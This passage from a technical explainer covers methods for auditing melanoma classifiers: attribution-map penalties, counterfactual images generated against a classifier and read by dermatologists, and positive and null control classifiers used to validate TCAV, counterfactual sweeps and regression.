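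Two of their training methods penalised the network when its attribution map did not concentrate on the garment. Another had no such penalty and instead trained the network on extra copies of the images that showed only the garment. The researchers then tested all the networks on images in which the shortcut no longer matched the garment.

The map penalties increased the share of the map's scores that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on isolated garments improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less than the penalties did. This training helped most with patches and backgrounds, which are easy to cut away, and less with the colour cast, which also covers the garment. All these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same kind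 of test images.

For the strongest patch shortcut, combining the methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment, and made the maps look better. The researchers then replaced pixels with a neutral value in order of their scores, to test whether the highest-scoring pixels mattered most to the prediction. The corrected network's maps did worse on this test than the uncorrected network's. Dembinsky and colleagues concluded that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The uncorrected network's maps looked wrong because they highlighted the patch, but they accurately reflected how that network made its predictions.

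Penalizing a network's sensitivity to particular pixels can change its behaviour substantially, as VGG16's 48-point improvement with the black circle shows. But the attribution map is weaker evidence after such training, because the network has been trained to produce the desired map. An auditor of a corrected skin lesion classifier should therefore add the artifact to new images and measure the change in the logit, even if the maps now highlight only the lesion.

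## Counterfactual images read by dermatologists

An auditor who adds an artifact to new images has to choose the artifact first. Another approach is to train a second network, called a generator, to alter skin images until the output of the classifier under audit changes. The auditor doesn't specify which feature to alter, so the generator may reveal a shortcut that no one had thought to test for. But it produces only images, and a person has to compare them and name what changed.

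### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin lesion classifiers this way in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) gives a fuller account of the same work.

The researchers adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which uses three networks. The classifier stays fixed. The generator, *G*, takes an image *x* and a level *c* from 0 to 9, and returns an altered image that should make the classifier's output equal *t* = 0.05 + *c*/10. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs, and the generator trains against it so that the alterations look realistic.

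The generator learns by reducing the sum of three penalties:

total = *L*<sub>real</sub> + *L*<sub>target</sub> + 3*L*<sub>same</sub>

*L*<sub>real</sub> is low when the discriminator mistakes the altered image for a photograph. *L*<sub>target</sub> compares the classifier's output on the altered image, *p*, with the target:

*L*<sub>target</sub> = *t* ln(*t*/*p*) + (1 − *t*) ln[(1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*)]

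This is 0 when the output matches the target. If the target is 0.95 and the output is still 0.05, it is 2.65. To reduce it, the training software calculates how each pixel affects the output, which requires white-box access to the classifier.

*L*<sub>same</sub> keeps the picture recognisable as the same lesion:

*L*<sub>same</sub> = |*x* − *G*(*x*, *c*<sub>*x*</sub>)| + |*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*<sub>*x*</sub>)|

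Here *c*<sub>*x*</sub> is the level that matches the classifier's output on the original image. The first term requires the generator to leave the image unchanged when the output is already right, and the second requires it to restore the original from the altered version. The method's inventors gave *L*<sub>same</sub> a weight of 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered this to 3 to make the alterations visible.

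For the audit, they made a benign version of each image, with a target of 0.05, and a malignant version, with a target of 0.95. They compared the two versions with each other, so any flaw the generator adds to every image should appear in both.

The original method can cause false alarms, because its discriminator compares each generated image with real images that received a similar output. Suppose most images with high melanoma scores contain a ruler. A generated image with a high score then looks unrealistic without one, so the generator learns to add rulers even if the classifier ignores them. A concept direction computed from unbalanced images is inaccurate for much the same reason. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of every kind.

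They tested this change on a case where the right answer was known. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train two generators. The generator with the original discriminator altered the dot, while the one with the new discriminator left it alone, which was correct because the classifier had no chance to learn about dots. A matching test for missed shortcuts would use a classifier that relies on the dot and check that the generator alters it.

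### Five classifiers and 960 pairs

The classifiers came from universities, app stores and a competition:

- DeepDerm reproduces a well-known 2017 classifier whose developers reported accuracy similar to dermatologists'. It learned from both dermoscopic images and clinical photographs.
- ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier that learned only from clinical photographs. A later version has European approval.
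- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps for the public. Their developers have not published how they trained them.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. The winner combined 90 networks, and the researchers trained a substitute with three.

The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files. They could not audit several other prominent classifiers because the developers declined to share the weights.

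The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 and 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k, all showing melanomas or benign lesions that resemble them. Each of the five classifiers had a separate generator for each dataset, ten in all, and each generator took between a week and a month to train. The audit also measured the classifiers' accuracy on 282 images from DDI, which none of them could have trained on, and all five did poorly.

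Before the reading began, the researchers screened the generated images. They kept an image only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and both dermatologists found them free of visible flaws. The final set had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, with one pair per classifier for each image, or 960 pairs in total.

Two board-certified dermatologists, both members of the research team, read every pair independently. The software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers and hid which version was which. The dermatologists first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the features that differed and said which image showed more of each. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists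 could pick from the list or add to it. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would take each reader about 24 hours.

The researchers counted how often the readers recorded each feature. They linked a feature to malignant predictions if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one. They used the reverse rule for benign predictions.

### Which features changed

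The dermatologists recorded darker lesion pigmentation in most pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. The malignant version usually had the darker lesion, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it was not trained on. The table lists the next three most frequent differences in order.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical photographs |
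|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment network, pinker surrounding skin, visible small vessels in surrounding skin | Darker surrounding skin, number of colours in the lesion, uneven pigmentation |
| ModelDerm | Redness of the lesion, skin grooves, hair | Redness of the lesion, redness of surrounding skin, pinker surrounding skin |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment network, number of colours, skin grooves | Number of colours, uneven pigmentation, redness of surrounding skin |
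| SSCD | Atypical pigment network, patchiness, number of colours | Darker surrounding skin, redness of surrounding skin, brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pinker surrounding skin, blue-white veil, redness of surrounding skin | Darker surrounding skin, darker image overall, browner lesion |

Many of the changes inside the lesion match what dermatologists treat as signs of melanoma. These signs include dark pigment, several colours, an atypical network and a blue-white veil, and they mostly went with malignant predictions. Changes in the surrounding skin were less consistent. Brown spots went with malignant predictions for some classifiers and benign ones for others. Hair usually went with benign predictions in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Pinker skin also had opposite effects on different classifiers, and appeared most often with SIIM-ISIC, in 42%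 of dermoscopic pairs.

The researchers also used the pairs to examine individual mistakes. Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant, apparently because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. In another false alarm, Scanoma seemed to respond partly to the lack of a net-like texture in the surrounding skin, which is much harder to defend. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version it classified as malignant had a lighter, redder lesion with less hair around it.

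Attribution maps gave the researchers much less detail. They tried three kinds on SIIM-ISIC and learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion.

### Which findings have a separate test

To test the effect of pink skin without using the generator, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount and measured the average change in each classifier's output. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' readings had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, enough to take an output of 0.60 below a threshold of 0.50. Two other ways of shifting the colour gave similar results.

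This is good evidence that the classifiers rely on colour balance, which depends on lighting and camera settings. But the edit tinted both the lesion and the skin around it, so it does not show that the colour of the surrounding skin matters by itself.

Changing the brightness of the clinical photographs was less informative. DeGrave reports that the results varied considerably between three methods of changing it. The darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions could therefore still mean that a classifier gives people with darker skin higher malignancy scores, or that it responds to dim lighting. Some of the darkening was confined to the edge of the lesion, which in effect made the lesion larger.

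| Feature | Medical meaning | Evidence besides the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pigment, several colours, atypical network or blue-white veil in the lesion | Recognised signs of melanoma | No separate edit |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | May show sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma | No separate edit |
| Hair and skin grooves | May indicate the part of the body; grooves may also reflect age | No separate edit |
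| Pink tint | Probably none; depends on lighting and camera | Colour edits agree with the readings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Unclear; may be skin tone, shadow or camera exposure | Brightness edits gave conflicting results |

Most of the findings, including the reassuring ones about lesion pigmentation, therefore depend on the generator and the two readers. The researchers explained that existing tools could not add or remove a feature such as an atypical network without changing other features. Hair is easier to edit. Sizikova and colleagues trained a program that can remove it, and an auditor could use such edits to check the finding about hair.

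The researchers' wording also became more cautious. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that the classifiers consider the number of colours in a lesion. In the later version, DeGrave wrote that the counterfactual images varied the number of colours, which is closer to what the dermatologists' readings establish.

### Features the generator cannot draw

The dermatologists recorded 45 kinds of difference in the dermoscopic pairs. The list has a general entry for artifacts but none for rulers, ink, coloured patches or dark corners. The generators may have been unable to draw or erase these objects, so their absence from the list does not show that the five classifiers ignore them. DeGrave acknowledges that generators of this type are poor at making large changes in shape, and that the audit provides little information about features that seldom appear in the images.

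Rarity could explain the absence of ink. At the rate Wegley and colleagues counted in ISIC 2019, only two or three of the 100 dermoscopic images would contain it. Rarity explains the absence of rulers less well, because they would appear in roughly 14 to 20 of the images unless cropping or the quality check removed many. To test whether a generator can reveal reliance on rulers, an auditor would have to train it against a classifier known to rely on them.

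*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a different way of making the images that might avoid some of these limits. The method uses the classifier alone to work out the necessary changes. Its developers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

### Several changes in one pair

A generator usually changes several features together, and the classifier's output shows only their combined effect. Moving the output from 0.05 to 0.95 raises the logit by about 5.9. Suppose that darkening the lesion contributes 5.5 of this and removing some hair contributes 0.4. The dermatologists would record both differences, and the two would look equally important in a count of image pairs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn against treating the frequencies as effect sizes, and say that their method cannot show how features interact.

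Some of the recorded changes may have no effect on the classifier's output. The researchers argue that their new discriminator prevents such changes, and the red dot test supports this claim. But none of the three penalties directly rules out an irrelevant change if the result looks realistic and the generator can reverse it. The discriminator may even encourage one when two features nearly always occur together. If very dark lesions usually have several colours, a dark lesion with a single colour may look artificial, so the generator may add colours that the classifier ignores.

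Classifiers can also respond to slight pixel patterns that people cannot see. A generator trained through the classifier could exploit such a pattern while darkening the lesion, and the dermatologists would then name the darkening even though the pattern changed the logit. An auditor can check for this by copying one named change at a time into the original photograph and measuring the logit, as the researchers in effect did with the pink tint.

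### What the readers expect to see

Dermatologists know that melanomas tend to be dark and irregular, and this knowledge could influence which differences they notice. Hiding the labels only partly solves the problem, because readers can often guess which version is meant to be malignant. In this study, the readers had to choose the more suspicious image before listing the differences, which may have drawn their attention to the features behind that choice.

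The ModelDerm results suggest that the dermatologists' expectations did not determine their readings. For dermoscopic images, they recorded darker lesions in the versions that ModelDerm scored as benign, although they are trained to associate darker lesions with malignancy. They also disagreed with ModelDerm about which image looked malignant more often than chance would predict, whereas they generally agreed with the other four classifiers.

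Readers could still overlook features they don't expect. DeGrave notes that a specialist in dermoscopy may concentrate on the traditional diagnostic features, and that a classifier may use patterns that people have no name for. Letting the readers write in their own words helps, but someone still has to group their answers, and another team might have grouped them into a different list.

### How far dermatologists agree

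The two readers usually agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction, but one sometimes recorded the feature much more often than the other. Studies of ordinary dermoscopic images also show that such judgements can vary considerably.

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont et al., 2022), five dermatologists examined 200 images. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.46 for the presence of three or more colours, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network and 0.35 for a blue-white veil, but only 0.23 for prominent skin markings and 0.05 for structureless brown areas. Physical objects are much easier to agree on, and the DermArtifactDB annotators agreed almost perfectly on rulers and patches.

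Agreement may improve when the examples are clear. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues collected typical examples of 31 features from specialists for *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2024). Twenty experts labelled 248 of these images, five to an image. On the examples of a blue-white veil, pairs of experts agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was −0.11, which means agreement was worse than expected by chance.

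That odd result comes from how kappa estimates chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply that the experts reported a veil in 90% of their readings of these images. Two people who each answered "present" at random 90% of the time would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, slightly more often than the experts did. Liopyris and colleagues therefore preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC, which estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% and gives a score of 0.76. Agreement was excellent by that measure for eight of the 31 features. An auditor should report the raw agreement and how common the feature was, because the choice of statistic can reverse the conclusion.

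The experts agreed much less on where a feature was. The software divided each image into about 1,000 small patches, and the experts disagreed on 81.5% of the patches that any of them had marked. Expert outlines of an atypical network or a veil would therefore be a poor standard for judging an attribution map.

Dermatologists disagree partly because they define features differently. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* reports an online consensus meeting in which agreement on most features was poor between observers but good to excellent when the same observer looked again. Each expert apparently applied their own definitions consistently. Two observers can also agree well, as in *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, where kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. But two readers who agree in an audit might share definitions that other dermatologists would dispute.

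Broader categories also improve agreement. When Liopyris and colleagues merged the different kinds of pigment network into one category, agreement on its presence rose to 100%. Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, used six broad categories on the same images and recruited people through a phone app, mostly medical students and others without dermatology training. After practice and a screening test, typical users' agreement with the expert consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.71 for dots to 0.84 for networks. Auditors could collect many more readings this way, but broad categories hide important distinctions, such as the one between a typical network and an atypical one, which suggests melanoma.

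Comparing two versions of one lesion is probably easier than judging a single image, because the reader only has to say which version shows more of a feature. Readers may therefore agree more often in a counterfactual audit than these studies suggest. But listing every difference without prompting is harder, and a reader who overlooks a feature lowers its count.

### What expert labels can settle

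A dermatologist can say whether a ruler is present and whether a feature belongs to the disease, but not whether the classifier uses either. A classifier could rely on hair even if every dermatologist agreed that hair is irrelevant to melanoma.

Judgements of medical relevance can also change. Earlier studies suggested that classifiers used sun damage around a lesion to recognise actinic keratoses, which might have looked like a shortcut. According to DeGrave, later research found that this clue also helps people diagnose these lesions, and that sun damage surrounds melanomas more often than benign nevi. The brown spots in the counterfactual images may therefore be a legitimate clue for some classifiers. Their opposite effects on different classifiers still need explaining, because sun damage should not make a melanoma less likely.

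Agreement with dermatologists also does not show that a classifier is accurate. Scanoma agreed with the two readers most often about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better. Rahman and colleagues argue that an audit is only as good as the evidence that it finds what a classifier actually uses, and agreement between experts cannot provide that evidence.

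## Checking audit methods on classifiers with known targets

Researchers can test an audit method by training a classifier to detect one chosen feature, then checking whether the audit identifies that feature. Such a classifier is called a positive control. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues used positive controls to test four audit methods: counterfactual images from a diffusion model, two versions of TCAV, and a regression on concept scores. They also trained null classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels to see what results an audit produces when a classifier has learned nothing about melanoma.

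The controls were trained to detect clinical features from the seven-point checklist, such as pigmentation and blood vessels, rather than artifacts. Clinical features make a harder test than a planted timestamp or lens because they have vague borders, tend to occur together and lack exact labels. Some natural artifacts, such as a colour cast, present the same difficulties. The study also checks a reassuring kind of finding, that a classifier uses the same features as dermatologists, which tests with planted artifacts cannot check. But no control learned to detect rulers or ink, so the results don't show how often each method would find them.

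### Seven adjustable features

The counterfactual audit builds on an earlier definition. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier's output *f* as:

effect = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)]

E stands for an average over images, and do(*C* = 1) means that someone puts the concept into every image, instead of selecting images that already have it. They illustrated the difference with pictures of coloured bars. A network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red while 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough training images, the network did not use colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the effect was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

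Recolouring a bar is easy, but changing the pigment in a photograph of a mole requires a generator. Goyal and colleagues warned that generators can also learn correlations from their training images.

Rahman and colleagues trained their diffusion model on images from ISIC 2020, which contains 33,126 images, including 584 melanomas. The model has seven settings, each between 0 and 1, for pigment network, blue-white veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures. (Regression structures are scar-like or blue-grey areas where part of a lesion has faded.) The values used in training were estimates from a network called CBM-A, not expert labels.

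To test a classifier, the researchers fixed the random noise that each image starts from, the image's average colour and six of the seven settings. They then raised the seventh setting from 0 to 1 in steps and recorded the melanoma logit of each image. They measured the setting's effect as the average change in the logit when the setting goes from 0 to 1, over 32 or 64 starting points. They repeated this sweep from four sets of starting values. Two sets used the estimated features of real benign lesions and real melanomas, and the other two were artificial prototypes of each class.

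The generator first needed fixing because about 80% of its prototype images had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The researchers traced the fault to the starting noise, whose average colour largely determined that of the finished image. Adjusting the noise reduced the rate to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Without this fix, a colour-sensitive classifier would have been responding partly to the generator's error.

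They also checked whether each setting changed its own feature, using a second network, CBM-B, trained on the expert labels in Derm7pt. A setting passed if it raised CBM-B's score for its feature more than any other setting did. The settings for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures passed from all four bases, and the other three did not.

A setting can pass this check and still change another feature more than its own. The pigmentation setting raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil score by 7.2. It passed because no other setting raised the pigmentation score as much. A classifier that responds to the pigmentation sweep might therefore be responding to something that looks like a veil. CBM-B was also poor at distinguishing atypical from typical pigment networks in expert-labelled PH2 images (AUC 0.58), so its scores are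 weak evidence of whether a generated network looks atypical, which is the property that suggests melanoma.

### A control that learned the wrong feature

The researchers wrote a pass rule into their code before the first audit. Each positive control had to respond most strongly to its own target, with a positive and statistically significant effect, in at least three of the four bases. The largest effect in a null classifier had to be less than a quarter of the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers.

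The researchers built two classifiers as positive controls, one for pigmentation and one for the blue-white veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of training images with the highest CBM-A estimates for its feature from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation control passed in all four bases, but the veil control failed in all of them, so the audit was invalid under the researchers' own rule.

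The veil control was faulty. Veils are rare, and only 41 of the 33,126 images had a CBM-A estimate of 0.5 or more, so most images in the "high veil" quarter had almost no veil. The two quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and 1.12 in pigment network. A network trained to separate them would mostly learn vessels and pigment network. The sweeps partly supported this explanation, since the vascular setting raised the control's logit by 4.9 and the veil setting raised it by only 1.2. The pigmentation setting also raised it by 4.9.

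The researchers' version of TCAV passed the same veil control. They had chosen its example images of a veil using the same CBM-A estimates, so the examples had the same excess of vessels as the control's training images. TCAV was therefore matching the same error in both sets of images.

The same thing could happen with rulers. Suppose a program labels images as containing a ruler but mostly responds to large lesions. A control classifier trained on those labels learns lesion size. The program's "ruler" examples also show large lesions, so TCAV indicates that the classifier relies on rulers. When an auditor pastes real rulers into images, the classifier's output does not change. Scoring both methods against the labels would wrongly favor TCAV over the pasting test, which is the sound method.

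A second fault could have caused the veil failure by itself. The veil setting had not passed the generator check, and the pigmentation setting strongly raised the veil score. Even a classifier that did detect veils might therefore have responded most to the pigmentation setting and failed. The result is almost no evidence of whether the audit could detect reliance on a veil.

A common test of attribution maps compares a trained network's maps with those of a randomised one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and task chosen for the test, so a poor result can be due to the test rather than the attribution method.

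### Matched pairs

Rahman and colleagues then built controls from matched pairs. For pigmentation, they took each image with a high pigmentation estimate and looked for an unused image with a low one, the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six features. They measured similarity as the distance

*d* = √[Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)²]

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> are the two images' values for feature *i*, in standard deviations. They kept a pair only if *d* was at most 0.5, or 1.0 for regression structures. Two images that differ by 0.2 in two features and by 0.1 in the other four have a distance of 0.35, so they would form a pair. A difference of 0.6 in the veil estimate alone would rule a pair out.

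The paired images differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target feature and, on average, by no more than 0.158 in any other feature. Statisticians have not agreed on a limit for differences in the non-target features. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers*, a medical study that used matching, cites suggested limits of 0.10 and 0.25.

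The researchers made matched controls for the four features whose settings had passed the generator check. Each feature had four controls, three of them ResNet50 networks and one a vision transformer. They then applied all four methods:

| Method | Controls passed, CBM-A labels | Controls passed, CBM-B labels | Agreement between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
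| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum version | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.21 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 |

The last column is the average rank correlation between the results for networks of the same design trained from different random seeds.

In the counterfactual audit, raising the target setting from either of the two realistic bases increased the control's logit by 3.1 to 8.8. The 16 successes are closer to four as evidence, one for each feature, because the four controls for each feature learned from the same pairs.

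CBM-A had labelled the pairs and supplied the values for training the generator. If CBM-A mistook shadows for pigment, both the control and the pigmentation setting would involve shadows, and the audit would pass even though neither involved pigment. The researchers therefore made a second set of controls with labels from CBM-B. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. For regression structures they found only 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50, so they could not repeat that test.

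The second set reduces the problem but does not remove it, because CBM-A and CBM-B learned from the same Derm7pt images and may share mistakes. Each set of pairs was also balanced only by its own labels, and some of the other features differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations when measured with the other network. Even for a well-balanced control, only the training target is known, so a pigmentation control might have learned a property that usually accompanies pigment.

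The researchers' version of TCAV passed 11 of the 12 ResNet50 controls but none of the four vision transformer controls. One possible reason for the transformer failures is that the researchers averaged activations over all the image patches, while a standard vision transformer's output depends on a separate summary position. The other version came from Captum, a software library for interpreting networks, and the researchers ran it with default settings on only three matched controls. It passed none of them, which suggests caution about those defaults but doesn't establish a failure rate for TCAV.

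### Why TCAV must score 0 or 1 in some layers

Captum's TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases. A TCAV score is a share of images, so intermediate values such as 0.3 or 0.8 should be common. The network's design explains much of the clustering at 0 and 1.

In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, each channel *k* has an activation *A*<sub>*kp*</sub> at each of *P* positions in the image. The network then averages each channel over the positions and applies a linear head, which multiplies the averages by fixed weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> and adds a constant *b*:

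*z* = *b* + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · (1/*P*) Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *A*<sub>*kp*</sub>

The rate at which the logit changes with any one activation is:

∂*z*/∂*A*<sub>*kp*</sub> = *w*<sub>*k*</sub>/*P*

The right-hand side contains no activations, so it is the same for every image. Moving all positions along a concept direction *v* changes the logit at the rate:

*S*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*v*<sub>*k*</sub> = *w* · *v*

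This value is also the same for every image, so if it is positive, every image counts and the score is 1. Otherwise the score is 0. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved this in *E-TCAV* for any layer followed only by a linear function and a constant.

A small change in the concept direction can therefore reverse the result. Suppose the head has weights (2, −1). A concept direction of (0.50, 0.87) gives a rate of 0.13 and a score of 1, while a direction of (0.40, 0.92), about six degrees away, gives a rate of −0.12 and a score of 0. If an auditor repeats the test 20 times with new comparison images and the rate is positive in 13 runs, the average score is 0.65. This is the share of runs with a positive rate, though it is easy to misread as the share of images in which the concept matters.

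Aslam and colleagues still recommend using this layer, because one multiplication replaces a separate calculation for each image and the scores usually agree with those from the layers just before it. They also advise using pattern-based CAVs, which reduced the average standard deviation of the scores between runs from 0.25–0.31 to 0.11–0.23 in their ISIC 2019 networks.

Another remedy is to replace the all-or-nothing count with a graded one. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) divides each rate by its standard deviation across repeated concept directions, then converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the rates of 0.13 and −0.12 become 0.74 and 0.27 instead of 1 and 0, so an auditor can see that neither result is firm.

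Saturation probably made TCAV less informative in Rahman and colleagues' study, but it doesn't explain the failures with vision transformers. The researchers traced the saturation to two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, and their own version of TCAV passed nearly all of the ResNet50 controls.

They also found a fault in Captum. The software reported that its concept directions separated the two groups of images with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, even for a toy example in which the groups were perfectly separable. The fault did not affect the TCAV scores, but an auditor who used the reported accuracy to decide which concepts the network encodes would have discarded every concept.

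### Why matched controls favour regression

The regression method works only with real images. The researchers scored 969 test images with CBM-B, then predicted the classifier's logit from the seven feature scores and the average colour. They took the feature with the largest coefficient to be the one the classifier uses. This method recovered every target, but the test is circular for the 12 controls with CBM-B labels, because the scores that predict the logit also defined the labels.

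Correlated features are the main difficulty for a regression. Suppose a classifier's logit depends only on pigmentation, and the veil is correlated with pigmentation at 0.8. If the veil score is exact but the pigmentation score contains as much noise as signal, the regression coefficients per standard deviation are 0.37 for pigmentation and 0.59 for the veil. The veil has the larger coefficient because its score provides information about pigmentation that the noisy pigmentation score lacks. With no correlation, the coefficients would be 0.71 and 0.

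Matching removes most of the correlation between the target and other features in a control classifier's training images. Using those other features would therefore add little to the control's accuracy, and a feature's association with the control's output is nearly the same as its causal effect. A melanoma classifier is trained on images in which dark pigment, veils and vessels occur together, and it may use a mixture of them. Success on matched controls does not show that regression can separate the effects of the features in such a mixture. The 969 test images were not matched, so the regression still had to account for some correlation, but the controls' simple behaviour made this easier.

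The two methods disagreed on six melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. Regression gave vascular structures the largest coefficient in all six and gave regression structures a negative coefficient. In the counterfactual audit, the pigmentation sweep raised the logit by 2.77 on average, the regression-structures sweep by 2.17, and the vascular sweep by only 0.29.

The generator's side effects explain part of this. The vascular setting also weakened the pigment network and altered other features. In a later analysis, the researchers divided each logit change among the changes that CBM-B measured. The added vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while reductions in other features lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. An auditor who looked only at the sweep would have concluded that the classifiers made little use of vessels.

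In the pigmentation sweep, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the effect, so that setting is less of a concern. Colour accounted for 0.38 to 1.40 logits, about as much as pigmentation. Changing only an image's average colour moved the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, so these classifiers may also be sensitive to lighting and camera settings, as DeGrave and colleagues found for other classifiers. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logit changes, and the disagreement over regression structures remains unexplained.

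### What 18 null classifiers revealed

A response of 2.77 logits is hard to interpret without knowing how a classifier that had learned nothing about melanoma would respond. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of attribution maps in which the network is retrained on shuffled labels. It argued that a map cannot explain what the network has learned if it looks the same afterwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. It describes a similar result in which a probe on a language model with random weights could still predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive.

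Rahman and colleagues began with one null classifier, which easily passed their rule limiting the ratio of null to melanoma effects to 0.25. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.02. But its logits also varied much less on real images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits, the ratio rose to 0.47, well above the limit.

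They trained 17 more null classifiers, each with a different shuffle, and found responses in these too. The significance test flagged 13% of the combinations of setting and base as positive effects. The test treats each generated sequence of images as a separate observation, so it can show that a particular classifier responds to a setting, but not that the classifier learned the response from melanoma labels. A null classifier might respond to dark pigment because it memorised a few dark images or started from weights learned on everyday photographs.

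Ranking the features did not solve the problem. Pigmentation produced the largest response in 11 of the 18 null classifiers, and 4 of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation controls under the rule that all 16 matched controls had satisfied. The researchers therefore calculated a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target − largest effect of any other setting) / standard deviation of the logits on real images

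Suppose a control's logit rises by 0.6 with its target and by at most 0.2 with any other setting, and its logits have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its margin is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8. A null classifier's logit might also rise by 0.6 with the target, but by 0.5 with another setting. If its logits have a standard deviation of 1.0, its margin is (0.6 − 0.5)/1.0 = 0.1. The two classifiers have the same target effect and top-ranked feature, and only the margin distinguishes them. Multiplying all of either classifier's logits by ten would not change its margin.

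All 16 controls for pigment network and vascular structures (eight per feature, counting both sets of labels) had larger margins than any null classifier, as did seven of the eight controls for pigmentation. The four controls for regression structures had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so they responded about as much to another setting as to their target. Their earlier passes are therefore weak evidence that the audit can identify regression structures.

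The null classifiers also provide a baseline for the melanoma results. The average pigmentation effect was 1.01 standard deviations of the logit in the six melanoma classifiers, compared with an average of 0.23 and a 95th percentile of 0.88 in the null classifiers. Pigmentation raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, including nine new ones, and in all six trained on HAM10000. The effect of regression structures also exceeded the null level in the original six classifiers, but it was clear in only one of the HAM10000 classifiers.

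Eighteen null classifiers are too few for a conventional significance test. If *n* of *R* null classifiers have an effect at least as large as the one observed, the p-value is:

*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*R* + 1)

With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is (0 + 1)/(18 + 1), or 0.053. With 20, it is 0.048. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs leave out the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, which can produce an impossible p-value of 0.

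### Small images and shared data

The generated images measure 128 by 128 pixels. At that size, a hair or ruler mark three pixels wide in an image 600 pixels across would shrink to about 0.6 pixels, so such a generator would be poorly suited to auditing fine artifacts. The images also differ from photographs in ways that affect the classifiers. The six ISIC 2020 classifiers had AUCs of 0.870 to 0.913 on real test images, but the melanoma classifiers had AUCs of only 0.629 to 0.677 when separating generated melanomas from generated benign lesions. A classifier's response to a generated image may therefore poorly predict its response to a patient's lesion.

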